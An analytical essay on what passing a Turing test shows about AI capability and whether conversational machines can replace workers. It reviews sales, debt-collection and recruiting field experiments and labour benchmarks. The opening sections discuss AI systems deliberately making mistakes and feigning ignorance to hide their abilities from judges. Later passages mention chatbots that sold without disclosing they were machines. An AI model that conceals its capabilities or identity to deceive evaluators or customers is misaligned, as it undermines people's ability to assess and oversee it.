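To pass, a very capable system also has to conceal some of its abilities. Turing suggested that a machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its speed and accuracy would otherwise expose it. He also pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his arithmetic would be too slow and inaccurate.

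Speed is the easier advantage to hide. A person typing 40 words a minute needs about a minute and a half to write a 300-character message, while a language model can produce one in a few seconds. A built-in delay like the one in Jones and Bergen's games removes the difference.

Knowledge is harder to hide, because a witness who can explain tax law, organic chemistry and Finnish grammar in the same conversation probably isn't a 20-year-old student. Jones and Bergen note that a model has to appear ignorant of things most people don't know. It also has to do this consistently, so if it writes that it never understood algebra, it shouldn't solve an equation ten minutes later.

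Suppose a judge asks two models to solve a difficult integral. One cannot solve it, and the other can but is imitating a student who dislikes mathematics. Both reply that they have no idea, so the judge cannot tell that one is much better at mathematics. The same thing happens with any question too hard for the person a model is imitating.

Greater capability should therefore raise a system's win rate only up to a point. Once the system can do everything its persona could do in a conversation, extra knowledge and speed can't make it more convincing, and they will count against it if they show, as they did against ChatGPT-4 in Restrepo Echavarria's experiment. Block had foreseen the related problem that judges might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style of thought.

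Concealment also takes some skill, since the system has to predict what an ordinary person is likely to know. But a persona prompt makes this easier by specifying the character.

### What a long test by experts would add

A long test with expert judges would be much better evidence of general capability. Jones and Bergen point out that most benchmarks are narrow and have fixed questions, so a high score may reflect memorised answers or shortcuts. A judge can invent a question no model has seen and follow up on whatever seems weak in the answer.

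Two hours would also make consistency much harder. If a witness makes four statements about their life, only six pairs of statements could conflict, but with 80 statements there are 3,160 pairs. The machine would have to remember what it had said about its brother an hour earlier, and notice when a new story about a childhood holiday didn't fit. A language model that can refer back to the whole conversation would still have to use that information to avoid contradictions.

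The judge would have time to test learning and reasoning as well. French suggested that general intelligence involves learning new concepts, adapting old ones and seeing analogies. A judge could teach both witnesses an invented card game, play a few rounds by text, change a rule and ask how this affects the best strategy. An expert would choose tasks that are easy for most people and hard for language models. A machine that passed many such tests would have few such weaknesses left, at least in tasks that fit into a conversation. The questions would also come closer to the wide sample that Shieber's argument requires.

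How much ability such a test could reveal would still depend on the human witnesses. A machine can decline to prove a theorem without arousing suspicion if the witnesses are ordinary adults, but not if they are all mathematicians. Barnett's question on Metaculus requires human witnesses with an expert-level understanding of AI, so a machine in that test would risk suspicion if it claimed not to know the subject. But whichever witnesses were chosen, judges could not distinguish a machine that matches the humans from one that greatly surpasses them and hides it.

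A text conversation doesn't test some abilities, such as learning the video game or assembling the model car in Metaculus' two questions on general AI. A forecaster who expects a machine to pass a two-hour text test could reasonably doubt that it will soon do either.

### Inferences from a pass and from a failure

A pass sets a lower limit on what a system can do. A system that wins half of its five-minute games against attentive judges can hold an ordinary conversation in character, and it almost certainly isn't looking up its replies in a complete table. We can't infer that it would do well in subjects the judges didn't raise, or keep up the performance for two hours. A pass in a long test by experts would support much broader conclusions about memory, learning and reasoning, up to roughly the level of the human witnesses.

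A system's failure doesn't set an upper limit on its general capability, because it may have failed by being too knowledgeable or by behaving like an assistant. Failure is better evidence of weakness if somebody has made a serious effort to help the system pass. The small Llama model's losses are informative because it had a prompt designed to make it seem human.

A witness's behavior during the test is often more informative than the verdict. A machine may give itself away by solving a hard problem instantly, which shows an ability. The judge may also take a machine for a person even though it forgot the rules of a card game ten minutes after learning them, which is a specific weakness.

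## Whether passing indicates that a machine could replace a worker

Jones and Bergen call the Turing test "a measure of substitutability", meaning that it tests whether a system can stand in for a real person without the other party noticing. They argue that machines that imitate conversation well enough could automate jobs. From their own experiments, they draw the narrower conclusion that models could handle the brief exchanges in some jobs without being detected.

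The narrower claim fits their evidence better, because they tested only brief exchanges. But it doesn't establish how well the machine would do those parts of the job. A witness in a Turing test only has to seem human, and doesn't have to issue a refund or reset a password. An employer cares about economic substitutability, the degree to which a machine can do a paid job in place of a person at acceptable quality and cost. A machine may answer a customer's complaint without being detected and still fail to solve the problem.

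### Going undetected and doing the job

A machine can go undetected or not, and it can do the job or not. All four combinations have real examples.

| | The machine does the work about as well as people | The machine does much worse than people |
|---|---|---|
| **People don't notice it** | Chatbots that sold loan renewals by phone | GPT-5.2, given freelance projects |
| **People know what it is** | An AI system that interviews job applicants | An automated debt collector |

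If passing were a good guide to whether a machine could replace a worker, nearly all examples would be in the top left or the bottom right. Judges in the small Finnish test did no better than chance at telling ChatGPT 5.2 from a human, but GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Conversely, the job interviewer told every applicant that it was an AI and still did the work at least as well as human recruiters.

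### Useful machines that are easy to identify

Some forecasters object to the adversarial Turing test as a definition of advanced AI because judges might still be able to identify a machine long after AI had transformed the economy. A judge needs only one reliable difference between machines and people, and many such differences don't matter to an employer or are even an advantage. For example, a judge would immediately recognize a program that read a 40-page contract in three seconds as a machine, but a law firm would pay extra for that speed.

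The same forecasters point out that a machine might also pass and have little economic effect, because regulators restrict it or because it costs more to run than a person's wage. A forecast date for a pass could therefore be too late or too early as a date for economic change. They suggest instead forecasting economic growth or AI's share of the economy's inputs. Those figures are easy to check, but they respond slowly to new capabilities and leave out much of the value of free services.

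The argument is strongest for work whose product is separate from the worker, such as accounts or software. It is less clearly right for jobs that consist mainly of conversation, where customers may care whether they are talking to a person or a machine. Several companies have let researchers test this with real customers, borrowers and applicants.

### Selling with and without disclosure

The best-known experiment is Luo and colleagues' *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%, which implies that it sold only about 0.8 times as much as an inexperienced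 worker.

Chatbots made about four-fifths fewer sales when customers knew they were talking to a machine. Those customers were curt with the chatbots and thought them less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in sales to this attitude, not to any lack of competence in the chatbots.

This supports the claim that machines can take over brief exchanges undetected, but it also shows that they can do so without passing a Turing test. The chatbots did this years before any language model passed a three-party test. The calls were scripted, customers gave their answer within about a minute, and nobody had told them to look for a machine. An adversarial judge would probably have exposed these chatbots with one unexpected question.

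Disclosure had a much smaller negative effect in a later experiment. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2025) studied a truck-sharing platform whose automated dispatcher phoned 11,000 drivers. Disclosing at the start of the call that the dispatcher was a chatbot reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. Adding interjections and filler words raised that probability by more than 5.6%, made conversations about 25% longer, and increased drivers' intention to accept an order by about 10%. These additions helped even when the chatbot had disclosed what it was.

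The two experiments can't show that people have become more tolerant of machines, because one measured purchases and the other measured responses. The calls also had different purposes, since the loan seller was asking for a commitment and the dispatcher was offering the driver work. But Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers who had used AI before, which is a reason to expect the penalty to shrink as more people use AI.

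The newest comparison comes from a company that sells the machine it tested, so it is best read as a company's claim. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a language model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, which introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Between May and September 2026, software randomly assigned visitors to 20 websites with staffed live chat to Javo, human staff or other conditions. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo bought, booked or enquired, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person.

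The comparison leaves out everyone who never typed a message. If the words "AI shopping assistant" put some customers off before they began, they are missing from the 11.26%, and the two groups who did chat may differ in how keen they were to buy. The paper's revenue figures also can't have been final, because they are supposed to deduct refunds made up to 30 days after the trial ended on 30 September, and the paper came out in early October. If an independent team confirmed the result, it would be strong evidence that shops can replace chat staff with a machine, even when customers know it is a machine.

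A machine can also create value without replacing anyone. Tannenbaum cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues (2025) on a large international retail platform, where a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. The alternative to the chatbot was no service at all, so the gain doesn't show how the chatbot would compare with a salesperson.

### Debt collection

An automated debt collector did clearly worse than people. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large online lender in China that uses both human and AI callers. The AI callers spoke in a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily tell was not human. They understood speech, sorted the borrower's reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script.

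The lender permanently assigned nearly all overdue debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to AI callers, while larger debts went to human callers by the sixth day at the latest. The researchers compared debts just below and just above this limit, because those debts should otherwise be alike. After a month, the AI callers had collected about nine percentage points less of the overdue amount, and after a year they were still about five points behind.

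For some larger debts, the lender chose at random whether AI or human callers would handle the first few days. By the fifth day, the AI callers were 12 points behind. Human callers then took over all the cases, and the gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30. It barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also slightly more likely to miss later payments.

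On the first call a borrower answered, the AI was 21 percentage points less likely to get a promise to pay. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, so they didn't simply refuse to talk to a machine. But the conversations were 31 seconds shorter, and borrowers were less likely to keep promises they made to the AI.

Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. If so, a better language model would not close the whole gap as long as borrowers knew they were talking to a machine. Alternatively, the script may have been unpersuasive. Every AI caller in the study was both scripted and recognisable as a machine, so the results can't separate the two explanations. The callers also date from 2021 to 2023, and current voice systems can handle a much wider range of replies. Repeating the experiment with a modern system that identifies itself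 as a machine in half of the calls would show how much of the gap is due to borrowers knowing what they are talking to.

The lender used AI callers anyway. With the human callers' pay subtracted, the AI was as cost-effective as people on small debts and less cost-effective on larger ones. This comparison leaves out the cost of developing the software and the indirect costs of employing people. The lender cared about how much money was at stake in each case, which a Turing test does not measure.

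### Job interviews

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a large field experiment at a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A human recruiter interviewed some applicants, an AI voice agent called Anna interviewed others, and a third group could choose between the two. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and the applicant's standardised test score, and made the hiring decision.

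The main results compare the 53,660 applications randomly assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer, a figure given in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Applicants received offers after 9.73% of AI interviews and 8.70% of human interviews. Those interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month.

There is no sign that the firm had lowered its standards. More offers would lead to more starts even if the extra recruits were worse, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were also 6% more likely to be employed after a month. In the newest version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers were no less productive.

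Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to conduct lower-quality interviews. Applicants found the AI significantly less natural to talk to. About 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to speak to a machine, and technical problems affected 7%. Even so, 78% of applicants who could choose picked the AI, and those who did tended to have lower test scores.

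Anna's advantage seems to have been consistency. Its interviews covered more topics on average, and the 2026 version emphasises that they varied less than those of a large group of recruiters. When many people conduct the same interview, some of the variation in applicants' results comes from the interviewers. Removing that variation does not help a machine pass a Turing test, and a witness who worked through a fixed list of topics would probably look suspicious.

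The experiment shows that a machine can replace people in one stage of recruiting. Recruiters still evaluated the applicants and made the decisions, and they relied more on the language test when the AI had done the interview. Jabarian says that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. After the study was finished, he accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm, which had no role in the analysis.

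Another pair of field experiments, sometimes relevant to the same question, tested whether AI interviews help recruiters choose candidates. Aka and Palikot (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, found that candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed a later human interview more often than candidates shortlisted from résumés alone. The differences were 17.5 and 20 percentage points, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8, so only the 17.5-point difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The human interviewer didn't know how a candidate had been shortlisted. Firms had previously reserved these interviews for a few finalists, so the AI mostly did work that nobody had been doing. Some applicants dropped out instead of completing the AI interview.

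### What a duty to disclose changes

In the European Union, a company can no longer rely on customers not knowing that they are dealing with a machine, because Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. Article 50 became applicable in August 2026, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026).

This removes the commercial value of going undetected for any company that obeys the rule. Suppose two machines are equally good at selling, but one would win 70% of its games in a three-party Turing test and the other 20%. If both must disclose that they are machines, the better imitator loses its advantage. A company covered by the rule should care about how the machine performs with customers who know it is a machine, which the interview experiment measured. The rule would have removed most of the value of the 2019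 sales chatbots.

Some skills that help a machine pass could remain valuable. The truck drivers responded better to a voice with filler words even after it had disclosed that it was a chatbot. A company might therefore still pay for natural speech to make a machine more pleasant to deal with. Fraudsters will ignore the rule, so a machine's ability to go undetected still matters for forecasting crime.

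*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a preregistered experiment with a British sample in the last week of July 2026, which found that telling people a chatbot is trying to persuade them makes it less persuasive. A sales chatbot that only has to disclose that it is an AI might therefore sell more than one that also has to disclose that it is trying to persuade the customer.

### Three tests based on jobs and money

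In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which machines pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. It comes closest to measuring whether a machine could replace a worker. It also gives partial credit, whereas a Turing test is either passed or failed.

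Nilsson's measure is difficult to apply because somebody has to draw up the list of jobs and decide what counts as acceptable performance. Jobs also change when machines take over parts of them. In the interview experiment, recruiters stopped interviewing some applicants but still evaluated them, and it is unclear whether the machine should count as having done half a job or none. The measure also leaves out cost, so a machine that could do every job at ten times the usual wage would score 100% even though it would replace hardly any workers.

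Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to find a product, deal with suppliers and sell to customers, and anyone could check how much it made. In September 2025, Metaculus users put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 12%, far lower than the chance they gave of an AI passing the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager.

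Suleyman's test requires planning and persistence that a conversation doesn't, but it is a poor guide to whether a machine could do an ordinary job. Most employable people couldn't turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. A machine could also pass by luck. If each attempt had a 1% chance of doing so, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one pass 63% of the time. If many people had equally good AI traders, competition would reduce their profits, so the test could become harder to pass as the machines improved.

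The third proposal is the economic Turing test, described by Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An employer takes on an agent for a trial period of a month or more without knowing whether it is a person or a machine. If the employer decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed the test for that job.

A month of real work would reveal far more than a five-minute chat, including whether the agent meets deadlines, asks for help at the right time and learns from corrections. Hiding its identity is meant to stop employers from rejecting good work because a machine did it, and the 80% fall in loan sales suggests that this is a real danger. But as in the ordinary Turing test, an agent that does excellent work might fail because it doesn't seem human, for example if it answers emails within two seconds at four in the morning. A blind test also doesn't show whether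 employers who knew they were hiring a machine would tolerate its faults if it cost a fiftieth as much as a person, or refuse to give it access to confidential files.

### The Remote Labor Index

Benchmarks based on finished work avoid the problem of identity, because graders compare the machine's work with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025, makes this comparison for whole freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

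1. Professionals supply projects they have already completed. Each consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the finished product.
2. An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version.
3. Trained graders compare the two versions and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's as the commissioned work.
4. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the machine's version is at least as good as the professional's.

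The 240 projects include game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000. The graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% at launch, or six of 240 projects. The rate has risen quickly since then, and the Center for AI Safety reports 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The difference hardly matters, because with 240 projects the true rate for work of this kind could be anywhere from about 12% to 21%. Some of the increase comes from the stronger software tools that the Center gave the three newest models.

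An automation rate of 15.8% doesn't mean that clients could replace 15.8% of freelancers. If the failures were unpredictable, a client would have to check about six machine-made products to find one worth using. But clients would presumably learn which kinds of project a machine does well and send it only those. The rate also gives a $50 project the same weight as a $10,000 one, so a machine could complete many projects that are worth little in total. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate the dollar value of the completed projects, and how much cheaper the whole set becomes when each project goes to the human or machine that can do it at the lowest cost.

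The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each brief also contains everything needed to finish the job, but a real client may leave out something essential or change their mind halfway through, and a freelancer has to notice and ask. Neither the index, which involves no conversation, nor the Turing test, which is only conversation, would have predicted how well an AI interviewer would do.

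### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI also published in October 2025, covers a wider range of occupations with smaller tasks. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and graders compare the model's product with an expert's. OpenAI has released 220 of the tasks. The paper found that the best models were approaching the experts in quality and that performance had improved roughly linearly over time.

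In the same month, models came close to professional quality on GDPval and failed 97.5% of projects on the other benchmark. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, which language models do well. Their own index includes 3D models, videos and architectural plans, and requires an agent to finish the entire project. The GDPval result would therefore have been a poor basis for deciding whether to dismiss an architect.

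Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to accompany real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that a machine can do a whole profession. Much of a job is working out what needs doing, and whoever wrote a benchmark task has already done that for the model.

### Choosing a forecasting target

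The Remote Labor Index is a much better forecasting target than a conversation test for work that people deliver as files. The projects stay the same, graders apply a fixed standard, and scores still have plenty of room to rise. A question about when an agent will first reach 50% would also be easier to settle than most questions about Turing tests, as long as the Center for AI Safety keeps publishing results. GDPval is more useful as an early sign of which office tasks machines can help with. Its scores were already high when few employers could have handed an entire job to a machine, so forecasts of replacement based on it would tend to be too early.

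For jobs that consist of conversation, the best guide is a randomised comparison like the interview experiment, since neither benchmark suits them. In such a trial, people know when they are dealing with a machine, and the researchers measure what the employer wants from the job. The trial has to count everyone assigned to the machine, including people who leave when they find out it is a machine. It also has to be repeated for each kind of job, since a machine that interviews well may be bad at collecting debts.

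The economic Turing test would better predict replacement if the employer knew from the start which workers were machines. A machine would pass if the employer renewed its contract at a price that covered the cost of running and supervising it. Each job would take months to test, and a forecaster would still need to decide which jobs to include.
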